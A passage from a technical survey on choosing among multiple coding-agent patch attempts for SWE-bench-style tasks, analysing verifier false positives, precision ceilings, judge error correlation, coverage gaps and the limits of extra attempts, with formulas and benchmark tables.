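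The full selector added 14 tasks to that but required 21,635 test-suite runs. It differed from the ordering rule on 302 tasks, and on most of those either the change did not affect the result or the wins and losses cancelled out. The lead of 14 is hard to judge without a count of the tasks that only one of the two rules solved.

### Other pools

Other researchers have found the same pattern of a real gain and a remaining gap on SWE-bench Verified:

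| Study | Pool | pass@1 | best@k | pass@k | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrami and colleagues | 8 attempts, one model | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.6% | 51% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | 8 attempts, one model | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Yang and colleagues | 6 systems | 77.6% | 84.2% | 88.6% | 60% |

The rows can't be used to rank the selectors, because each one chose from a different pool. Yang and colleagues' selector runs no tests and calls no model. It compares the files and identifiers that the patches change, and favours patches that resemble others in the pool. Agreement among six different systems therefore provides a good deal of information about which patch is right. A further step, left out of the table, merges pieces of several patches and solves five more tasks.

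At the low end, selection in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) recovered only 25% of the gap between the models' average score and perfect selection. A language model chose among three patches, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, the chosen patches reached 78.2%, and perfect selection would have reached 84.4%. The chosen patches scored only 1.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5 alone. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on these 500 tasks can change by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a researcher reports, so a 1.4-point lead over one run of one model is weak evidence of an improvement.

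Weaker agents have much more to gain from better selection. Raghavendra and colleagues made 16 attempts per task with two smaller Qwen models. Picking an attempt at random solved 22.6% of tasks with one model and 39.6% with the other. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have raised those rates to 51.4% and 65.6%.

### Correct patches with no visible mark

The main objection is that, without the hidden tests, a selector may have no evidence that distinguishes the correct patch from the other candidates. Sunkaraneni and colleagues proved that a pool can contain many correct answers without containing any information about which ones are correct.

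The username bug in Django, where two validators accept a name ending in a newline, shows how this could happen. Suppose one attempt repairs both validators and another repairs only the first. If the agents' tests try the bad name only on the first validator, both patches pass every test and their scores tie. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the shorter patch then selects the incomplete one.

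In the Kozuchi data, at least two different patches tied for the best score on 304 of the 495 tasks for which the selector had candidates, and the selector chose between them by length. Many of these ties were harmless because all the patches were correct. But only 234 tasks had eight correct patches, so at least 70 of the ties were on tasks where at least one attempt had failed.

Of the 126 tasks that the selector left unsolved on the official grader, 115 had a patch that applied cleanly but didn't fix the bug, and only six had a patch that broke existing behaviour. So rerunning the project's existing tests would have exposed few of the failures.

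Defenders of the first view can reply that one selector may detect a difference between correct and incorrect patches that another misses. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a language model the same pool of patches twice, the second time with more of the surrounding code. Recovery rose from 24% to 40%, so the model had missed detectable differences the first time. In the username example, too, the bug report names both validators, and one more test would break the tie.

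Other ties can't be resolved this way. If a bug report leaves two behaviours open and the hidden tests accept only one, a selector can only guess. The 34 tasks that the Kozuchi selector lost could be of either kind, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of tasks solved.

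## The case that an imperfect checker sets a ceiling

If a wrong patch passes every test a selector can run, more attempts won't expose it and may produce more patches with the same fault. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full statement of this view in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They study a loop in which a model keeps writing solutions until a verifier accepts one. A verifier is a test suite or model that accepts, rejects or scores a single candidate. Writing more solutions doesn't change how often the accepted ones are correct, so a verifier that accepts some wrong solutions limits the loop's accuracy at any budget.

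### Unlimited attempts with weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit on HumanEval, the set of short Python tasks on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, and on MBPP, a similar set. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests, to determine whether a solution was really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+.

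One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The function passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended ones.

With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy would equal the share of its test-passing solutions that are correct. Across models, this share rose almost linearly with pass@1, so weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the tests. Many of them would be less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one. This undercuts Brown and colleagues' cost comparison, which assumed perfect selection.

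The ceiling came mostly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the solutions that passed the original tests were wrong. On the other tasks, the ceiling was so high that it mattered little.

The original tests were also written by people and accepted every correct solution, which made them an unusually good verifier in that respect. A selector for bug fixes usually has to generate its own tests, which can reject correct patches as well as accept incorrect ones. Stroebl and colleagues expect these false rejections to make the problem worse, but they didn't test that.

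### How many attempts to make

A wrong patch that passes the checks can do more harm than no patch. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct solution a value of 1, no solution a value of 0, and a wrong solution that passed the tests a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They treated computing as free. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty is high enough, it is best to make no attempts.

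The attempts are independent, so it may seem odd that later ones are riskier. The reason is that easy tasks drop out early. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two difficulty levels, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following probabilities for each attempt, provided the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones:

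| Attempt | Task is easy | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 15.2% | 21.2% | 58% |

If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt loses value on average. If it does twice as much harm, even the second attempt loses value on average.

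*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) provides some support from mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that a verifier had accepted, and the share of wrong ones was higher on problems that had taken more attempts.

The advice to stop after a few attempts is less general than the ceiling. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong solutions rose much more slowly, so the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty for errors was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The advice also depends on the size of the penalty, which is higher for a developer who deploys the patch than on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark scores a wrong patch the same as no patch, so the penalty is zero and another attempt doesn't lower the expected score in this model.

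### A formula for the ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the success rate on one task. It uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that an attempt is correct.
- t is the true positive rate, the share of correct patches that the verifier accepts.
- f is the false positive rate, the share of wrong patches that the verifier accepts.
- k is the number of attempts.

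An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The verifier accepts an attempt, correct or not, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). The selector submits a random accepted attempt, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all.

The verifier rejects all k patches with probability (1 − s)^k. If it accepts at least one, the submitted patch is correct with probability a/s, however many it accepted. The success rate is therefore

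(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^k).

As k grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. For p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a is 0.27, s is 0.41 and the ceiling is 66%:

| Attempts | Coverage | Success of the selected patch | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 3 points |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 18 points |
| 8 | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 34 points |

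The selection gap keeps widening even though the verifier is equally accurate in every row, so a growing gap does not mean that the selector has become worse.

With one attempt, the verifier lowers success from 30% to 27% because it rejects a tenth of the correct patches and the selector has nothing else to submit. Submitting a rejected patch when none is accepted would restore the 30%.

The ceiling can also be written as

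a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t)),

so it depends on the verifier only through the ratio of f to t. In the example, halving f raises the ceiling from 66% to 79%, while raising t to 1 lifts it only to 68%. Rejecting more wrong patches is usually worth more than accepting the last few correct ones.

The ceiling is much lower on hard tasks. With the same verifier, it is 19% when one patch in 20 is correct and 2% when one in 250 is. To raise the 2% ceiling to 50%, the verifier would have to accept only about one in every 280 wrong patches.

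The formula also implies that sampling can stop at the first patch the verifier accepts. Further attempts can't improve this selector's chances, because any other accepted patch is equally likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance cost 5% to 25% less, with about the same success rate. Spending the savings on unsolved problems, while also choosing which model to try next, raised the success rate by 0.56 points.

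### Averages across tasks

These calculations apply to one task at a time. Using a benchmark's average success rate in them gives misleading results, as it does when estimating pass@k. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average of 27% on MATH would imply 96% coverage after ten tries if every problem were equally hard, but its solve rates on the individual problems give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

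Averaging p across tasks distorts the ceiling in the same way. Suppose p is 0.6 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, with the same verifier as before. The average p is still 0.3, which would give a ceiling of 66%. The true ceilings are 87% and zero, which average 44%.

### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers give a score, and the selector submits the patch with the highest one. Iyengar's formula for the success rate is then

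k × p × E[H(Y)^(k−1)],

where Y is the score of a random correct patch, H(y) is the share of all patches that score y or less, and E is the average over Y. Any given attempt is correct with probability p, and H(Y)^(k−1) is the chance that its score beats the other k − 1. Multiplying by k covers all the attempts that could win. The formula assumes that scores never tie.

As the pool grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the scale. Success then depends on how many of the very highest-scoring patches are correct, even if such patches are rare. An invented verifier with three scores shows the effect:

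| Score | Share of correct patches | Share of wrong patches | Chance that a patch with this score is correct (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 78% | 10% |
| High | 78% | 20% | 63% |
| Top | 2% | 2% | 30% |

This verifier separates most correct patches from wrong ones. With ties broken at random, success rises from 30% with one attempt to 53% with four and 57% with eight. It then falls to 54% with 16 attempts and 39% with 64, because large pools usually contain a patch with the top score, and that score doesn't indicate whether a patch is correct.

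Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when this reversal occurs for normally distributed scores. It occurs if correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The turning point is roughly

exp(d²/(2w²)) attempts,

where d is the lead of correct answers in average score, and w is how much larger the standard deviation is for wrong answers. If d = 1 and w = 0.5, success starts to fall after about seven attempts. If w = 0.25, it takes about 3,000. Yano and colleagues scored mathematics and programming-contest answers with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for a reversal are common.

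*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit using the ROC curve, which plots t against f as the acceptance threshold changes. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches mp/(mp + 1 − p), where m is the slope of the curve at its strictest end. With m = 4.5 and p = 0.3, this gives the 66% in the earlier example. Results with small pools depend mostly on the lenient end of the curve, so they can't predict results with large pools. On one school word problem, two verifiers did equally well with few attempts but differently with more.

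A scorer that works well on one kind of task may fail on another. Iyengar used the combined score that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built from many weak verifiers. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by the combined score gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per answer.

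### Asking more judges

One way to reduce false acceptances is to ask several judges about each patch and follow the majority. If nine judges each had the t and f of the earlier example and their errors were independent, the majority would accept 2% of wrong patches, and the ceiling would rise from 66% to 96%.

Real judges tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Nine votes with that correlation carry as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a different panel,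 of ten judges, was worth about 3.5 independent ones. Neither panel judged patches, but patch judges could share errors too.

More judges can even lower the ceiling. This happens when a majority vote multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong patches by a larger factor than that of correct ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of fooling a judge, and the rest each have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because the majority accepts every answer in the first group. If the acceptance rate of correct answers stays at 90% and p is 0.4, the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%.

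Iyengar tested this with recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the majority of nine calls replaced a single call:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.052 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.026 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Effect on the ceiling | lower on 61% of tasks | higher on 86% of tasks |
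| Average ceiling | unchanged at about 72% | from 57% to 64% |
| Change in measured success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes could not expose them. The extra calls there mostly wasted money because gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others. On GPQA, the judges disagreed more usefully, and the gain was largest with 64 answers per question.

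A forecast based on the judges' average acceptance rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points on GPQA with 64 answers, about twice the actual gain. The judges' acceptance rates varied with question difficulty, which a single average doesn't capture.

### Tests on coding agents

Iyengar also applied the formulas to bug fixes, using 22 attempts by an R2E-Gym agent at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A language model, serving as the verifier, had scored each patch without running it. With one attempt per task, submitting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches.

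The best threshold depended on the number of attempts. Iyengar's planning method, which measures a verifier's errors on a sample of labelled tasks, set no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. On new tasks, these choices came within 0.33 points of the best choice on average, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch worked even better. With 16 attempts, it beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points, so the top scores on these patches were still informative.

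The verifier was less useful for selection than its overall accuracy suggested. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct patch higher than a random wrong one, was 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within a task. The overall figure also reflects the verifier's tendency to score patches for easy tasks higher than patches for hard ones. That tendency doesn't help selection, which only compares patches for the same task.

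These data support Iyengar's explanation better than they support using the formulas to forecast. From six attempts per task, Iyengar's best version of the top-score formula predicted success in larger pools with an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 points for a simple power-law curve. The formula was very sensitive to the shape of the upper tail of the score distribution, and assuming a normal distribution there made it underestimate success at 16 attempts by 7.4 points. Iyengar found no public data with more than about 25 graded attempts per task by one agent, so these tests can't show whether success on bug fixes eventually levels off.

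For a larger pool, Iyengar treated 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as 175 attempts at each task. Every system failed the same 26 of the 500 tasks, so even perfect selection would solve at most 94.8%. On 67 tasks, fewer than 5% of the systems succeeded. The systems shared no verifier, so this experiment tests only the predictions of coverage. Forecasts from small random samples of systems were off by about two points on average, no better than a power-law curve. Forecasts from small samples of the oldest systems were far too low, because later systems were much stronger.

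### Whether stronger models fool the checker more

A better model raises p, and therefore the ceiling, but its mistakes may also be harder to detect. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost perfectly in line with accuracy. The pattern was similar on MBPP.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have more false positives, because the two results use different measures. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, while Iyengar's f is the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept. Suppose the tests accept every correct solution. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and f is 5%, then 17% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and f is 30%, only 3%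 of its accepted solutions are wrong, because it makes far fewer mistakes.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with language models as judges. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, and the judges were much worse at rejecting the wrong answers of strong models than those of weak ones. This can help weaker models catch up. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. Stroebl and colleagues' conclusion that weak models can't catch up therefore depends on the verifier and on how far apart the models are.

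For verifiers that give scores, the effect seems to come from calibration. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

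Recalibration makes the two models comparable, but the reward models still accept wrong answers from both. A pass/fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger coding model would need to measure the suite's errors again and perhaps write harder tests.

### When attempts are not independent

Iyengar's formulas assume that attempts at the same task are independent. They don't model duplicate or near-duplicate patches, and Iyengar warns that this could bias the results, especially for large pools.

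Exact copies of a patch add no new candidates to the pool. If the 16 patches in the worked example are four distinct patches copied four times each, coverage is 76% instead of 99.7%, and selected success is 58% instead of 66%.

Separate attempts can also produce the same wrong patch, in which case a fixed test suite accepts all of them or none. Suppose every wrong attempt at a task produces the same patch, and the tests accept that patch on a fifth of tasks, so the average f is still 0.2. With many attempts, success approaches 100% on the tasks where the tests reject the wrong patch and 28% on the others. The average is 86%, higher than the 66% the formula gives for the average f, but the failures are concentrated on the tasks where more attempts can't help.

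The formulas also assume that the verifier judges each patch separately and doesn't improve as the pool grows. Selectors that compare patches can break that assumption. In Bahrami and colleagues' selector, each attempt added new tests as well as a new patch. If those tests catch different errors, f falls as k rises and the ceiling goes up, but the ceiling doesn't change if the tests all share the same mistake.

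## The case that correct patches are missing

Even a perfect selector fails on a task if the pool contains no correct patch. Some researchers think this is now the main reason tasks stay unsolved. Sunkaraneni and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They present a theory of when selection can work and an experiment in which nearly 90% of the remaining failures had no correct patch in the pool.

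### Coverage and identifiability

Sunkaraneni and colleagues argue that success requires both coverage and identifiability. Identifiability means that the selector has some evidence that distinguishes correct patches from wrong ones. More attempts improve coverage but not necessarily identifiability.

The proof uses a simple construction. A task has 100 possible answers, and all but one are correct. The agent produces every answer equally often, whichever one is wrong. Suppose a judge has to compare answers 3 and 8. To be useful, it must prefer 8 more than half the time if 3 is wrong, and 3 more than half the time if 8 is wrong. It can't do both, because the judge's input is the same in either case, however many more attempts it includes.

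A random pick would be right 99% of the time here, so the lack of evidence does little harm. The proof shows that no method can reliably beat a random pick without further evidence, such as a test run or an understanding of the bug report. In real pools, agreement between attempts can provide some evidence, because agents often produce the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, but the construction deliberately removes this link between frequency and correctness.

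### Turning a weak preference into a reliable choice

If a judge has even a slight preference for correct patches, repeated judgments can strengthen it. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' procedure, critics first look at each patch separately, and a patch drops out if any critic rejects it. Comparators then vote on every pair of surviving patches, and the selector submits the patch that wins the most pairs. The probability of failure is at most

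(probability that the pool has no correct patch) + k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²),

where

- k is the number of attempts;
- m is the number of critic calls per patch, and β is the probability that one call rejects a wrong patch;
- r is the number of votes per pair, which must be odd;
- 1/2 + σ is the probability that one vote prefers the correct patch to the wrong one.

The second term bounds the probability that some wrong patch survives the critic and beats a correct one. For any one pair, the wrong patch survives all m critic calls with probability at most (1 − β)^m, and the correct patch then loses the majority vote with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). There are fewer than k² such pairs, so multiplying the product of these bounds by k² covers them all. If every surviving correct patch beats every surviving wrong one, the overall winner must be correct. With five wrong survivors, each correct patch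 wins at least five pairs, while a wrong patch wins at most four.

A comparator that is right 60% of the time on a pair has σ = 0.1. The majority of 15 independent votes would be right 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes about 98%. The bound is more conservative and requires 359 votes per pair to guarantee a selection error below 5% with eight attempts and no critics.

This version of the bound assumes that critics never reject a correct patch. If each call rejects a correct patch with probability γ, the bound grows by mγ. Adding critics therefore removes more wrong patches but also raises the risk of rejecting the correct one.

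The bound also requires that, for a given pool, repeated critic calls on the same patch are independent of each other, repeated votes on the same pair are independent of each other, and the votes are independent of the critics' verdicts. Errors on different patches or different pairs can be correlated without affecting the bound.

Separate calls to a language model can plausibly meet these conditions, because the software draws new random tokens each time. Ensuring that σ is positive on every pair of a correct and a wrong patch is harder. A comparator that is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest also has 60% accuracy, but further votes only repeat its mistakes. Such cases exist in other fields. In Kohli's test of nine judges on 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong on 51, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Calling the same model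 again may help even less than calling a different one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

### Blind spots

The first term of the bound, the probability that the pool has no correct patch, may never reach zero. An agent may have no chance of solving some tasks, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues call blind spots. Neither more attempts by the same agent nor better judging can solve these tasks.

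A finite number of attempts can't measure the share of tasks an agent has no chance of solving. Suppose an agent always solves 80% of tasks, has a 5% chance per attempt on another 10%, and has no chance on the last 10%. The share of tasks without a correct patch is 16.6% after eight attempts, 14.4% after 16, and 10.1% after 100. The pass@k curve looks almost flat between eight and 16 attempts, although the agent could solve nearly a third of the tasks still unsolved at 16 with more attempts.

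A second agent reduces the blind spot only if it has some chance on tasks where the first has none.

### Eight attempts with GPT-5.4 nano

For the main experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The same model then served as critic and comparator. In those roles it ran no code and received at most 2,000 characters of the issue and 8,000 characters of each patch. The comparator judged every pair of patches in both orders, and a patch won only if it came out ahead both times. The prompt included a warning against preferring a patch because it made more changes.

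The selected patch was correct on 382 tasks (76.4%), and at least one of the eight patches was correct on 395 (79.0%). Of the 118 tasks left unsolved, 105 (89%) had no patch that passed the hidden tests. On the other 13, the selector chose an incorrect patch when a correct one was available.

Going from 8 to 16 attempts per task raised coverage by only one task, to 79.2%. The agent may be able to solve some of the remaining 104 tasks, but only very rarely. Others may have hidden tests that reject valid patches, so correct patches would count as missing.

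The published recovery of 78.3% uses the separate reference run, which scored 67.0%, as its baseline. With the 68.4% average of the pool's own eight attempts as the baseline, recovery was 75%. The 76.4% result is the best of six critic filter settings that the researchers tried on the same tasks, but this matters little because the lowest of the six was 75.8%.

Extra votes helped less than the theory suggests. With comparators alone, the share of tasks solved was 75.5% with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three, and 75.9% with 15. If the comparator had a positive σ on every pair, enough votes would have brought the result close to 79.0%. On some pairs, it probably either usually picks the wrong patch or picks at random.

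### Recovery and the causes of remaining failures

Two questions are easy to confuse. One is how much of the possible gain from selection a selector achieved, which is its recovery. The other is how many of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong patch. The answer to the second is

(pass@k − best@k) / (1 − best@k).

Four pools on SWE-bench Verified have very different recoveries, but most failures in each had no correct patch:

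| Pool | Recovery | Unsolved tasks | No correct patch | Correct patch not chosen | Failures due to choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 118 | 105 | 13 | 11% |
| Bahrami and colleagues | 51% | 126 | 92 | 34 | 27% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B | 27% | 195 | 126 | 69 | 35% |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier* | 25% | 109 | 78 | 31 | 28% |

In some pools, most of the tasks that a random pick would fail have no correct patch to choose. On the GPT-5.4 nano pool, a random pick would fail about 158 tasks, of which 105 have no correct patch. In Ma and colleagues' four runs of Claude Opus 4.8, it would fail about 75 tasks, and all four runs failed on 51 of them. Since a random pick has zero recovery, low recovery doesn't show that choosing is the main problem.

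Selection errors can cause most of the remaining failures even when a selector recovers most of the possible gain. On MATH500, the weighted combination of verifiers built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues recovered 75% of that gain. But almost every problem had a correct solution among its 100 samples, so about 79% of the remaining failures were selection errors.

The split also changes with the number of attempts. With a single attempt, every failure is a missing patch. With more attempts, some tasks gain a rare correct patch that the selector doesn't choose, so those failures move from "missing" to "not chosen" even if the selector stays the same. This explains part of the disagreement with Brown and colleagues, whose 250 attempts with a weaker model raised coverage by 40 points. If one of those attempts were picked at random for each task, nearly half of the failures would be on tasks that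 had a correct patch.

The number of tasks is more useful than either percentage when deciding what to improve. A perfect selector would solve 13 more tasks in the GPT-5.4 nano result and 34 more in that of Bahrami and colleagues.

### Giving the judge more information

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested identifiability directly. They used the same eight attempts per task, all by the model Qwen3.6-27B, and changed only the information available to the comparator. When it had only the issue and the patches, its choices solved 67.0% of tasks. When it also had access to the repository, its choices solved 69.6%, or 13 more tasks. Coverage was 79.2% in both cases, so the gain came entirely from better choices.

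The comparator called a tie on about a third of the pairs with one correct and one wrong patch, whether or not it had the repository. When it picked a winner, it was right 56% of the time without the repository and 63% with it. The researchers estimate σ by multiplying the share of decided pairs by the amount by which accuracy on those pairs exceeded one half, which gives 0.04 without the repository and 0.09 with it.

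The reported rise in recovery, from 24% to 40%, implies a pass@1 of about 63%, but the paper elsewhere gives 66.4% for a Qwen3.6-27B pool with the same coverage. If pass@1 was 66.4%, recovery would have risen from 5% to 25%, and the comparator without the repository would have been barely better than a random pick. The gain is 2.6 points either way.

As a critic, Qwen3.6-27B accepted 94% of correct patches and 96% of wrong ones, so a patch it accepted was slightly less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

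This experiment is some evidence that better selectors would solve more tasks. But even with the repository, about two-thirds of the 152 unsolved tasks had no correct patch in the pool.

### When a simple rule is as good or better

Sunkaraneni and colleagues applied the same comparison method, with three votes per pair and no critics, to pools from four models. They also tried several rules that need no judge:

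| Way of choosing | GPT-5.4 nano | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 68.4% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| First attempt | 68.4% | 68.6% | 54.8% | 61.8% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 70.0% | 67.4% | 57.4% | 62.6% |
| Shortest patch | 69.4% | 65.4% | 29.4% | 62.8% |
| Pairwise comparison | 75.7% | 72.3% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| Perfect selection | 79.0% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 74.8% |

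On the Gemma pool, every rule except a random pick beat the judge, even submitting the first attempt. The first attempt beat the average of the eight by more than chance would probably explain, so the later attempts may have run under worse conditions.

Similarity was the only rule that beat a random pick on all four pools, by 1.0 to 6.6 points. Choosing the shortest patch was best on the Gemma pool but solved only 29.4% of tasks on the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pool, 24 points below a random pick.

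On other kinds of task, judging sometimes added nothing or did harm:

- In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, the judges chose a correct plan 99.0% of the time. A simple program that checks plans did equally well and used less than a sixth of the tokens.
- On programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, judges and the problems' public tests both reached 75.2%.
- On GSM-Plus, a set of school word problems, critics alone chose correctly 62.8% of the time, less than the 66.9% from taking the most common answer. With eight answers per problem, the critics' top score was a tie 93% of the time. Pairwise comparison avoided most of these ties and reached 75.5%.
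- On CommonGen, where the output must include a set of required words, selection lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0%. The comparators' preferences didn't match the grading rule, which checks only for those words.

### Why further attempts add so little

One reason an agent might never write a correct patch is that it looks in the wrong place. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed most of that difficulty by supplying the files and line numbers that the human fix had changed, but not the new code. They studied three systems that retrieve relevant code from the repository and put it in the model's prompt: Agentless, KGCompass (which uses a graph of the repository) and ExpeRepair (which uses a memory of earlier repairs). They ran all three with DeepSeek-V3 on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and sampled ten patches per task.

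| Result | Agentless | KGCompass | ExpeRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, system finds the location | 28.0% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| One run, location supplied | 40.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% |
| Any of the first five samples correct | 46.4% | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| Any of five samples correct, best order in hindsight | 49.7% | 54.7% | 47.3% |
| Any of ten samples correct | 51.0% | 56.3% | 48.7% |

Knowing the location helped, but each system still failed on more than half the tasks with one run and on more than 40% with ten samples.

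Zhao and colleagues conclude that five samples capture 86.2% to 87.5% of the gain from ten, but they used the hidden test results to reorder the samples so that those adding the most solved tasks came first. In the original order, the first five still captured more than half of the gain, about 57% for Agentless, 63% for KGCompass and 72% for ExpeRepair.

The pools of ten patches also had little variety. When the researchers grouped similar patches, they found an average of only 1.7 to 1.8 groups per pool. Most later samples were variations on an approach the system had already tried.

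The pattern is similar for agents that explore the repository themselves. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) made five attempts at each of 300 tasks with GLM-5.1, a much newer model. One attempt per task solved 58.4 tasks on average, and the next four attempts added 13.1, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4. On tasks where all five attempts failed, the agent kept changing the same files. In an average pair of failed attempts, both changed 84% of the files that either changed. This overlap doesn't explain the failures, since those may have been the right files to change. Zhao and colleagues' results show that an agent can know where the fix belongs and still repeatedly write the wrong one.

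### Missing for one agent, present for another

A different agent often solves tasks that more attempts by the same agent do not. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the best system solved 169 tasks with ten samples, while the three systems together solved 199. Going from five samples to ten added only four or five tasks per system, even with the best ordering.

Sharing information between systems had a smaller effect on coverage. When Zhao and colleagues added KGCompass's evidence to Agentless's prompt, the share of tasks that Agentless solved with ten samples rose from 51.0% to 60.7%. But another system had already solved 32 of the 37 tasks that Agentless newly solved. Together, the six combinations of added evidence solved only 14 of the 101 tasks that none of the three systems had solved before.

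Only 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified went unsolved by all 175 systems that Iyengar pooled. GPT-5.4 nano produced no correct patch for 105 tasks, so other systems solved at least 79 of those. A stronger or different agent could supply correct patches for these tasks, though a selector would still have to recognise them.

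## The case for choosing earlier or combining attempts

A developer who picks among finished attempts must run all of them to completion before comparing any, and can then choose only a patch that a single attempt produced. Some researchers try to avoid that computation by intervening while an attempt is still running, so that it goes wrong less often. Others run every attempt in full and build the final patch from parts of several.

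### The price of whole attempts and of single steps

At every step, the model rereads the record of the attempt so far, so a wrong turn costs money when the agent takes it and again at every later step. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of spending more on a task. If everything the model reads during an ordinary attempt costs x and everything it writes costs y, then k complete attempts cost k(x + y), plus the cost of scoring them.

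The alternative is to sample several candidate actions at some steps and run only the best. If the agent does this at a share c of its steps, with n candidates each time, one attempt costs about

(1 − z) × { x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy) },

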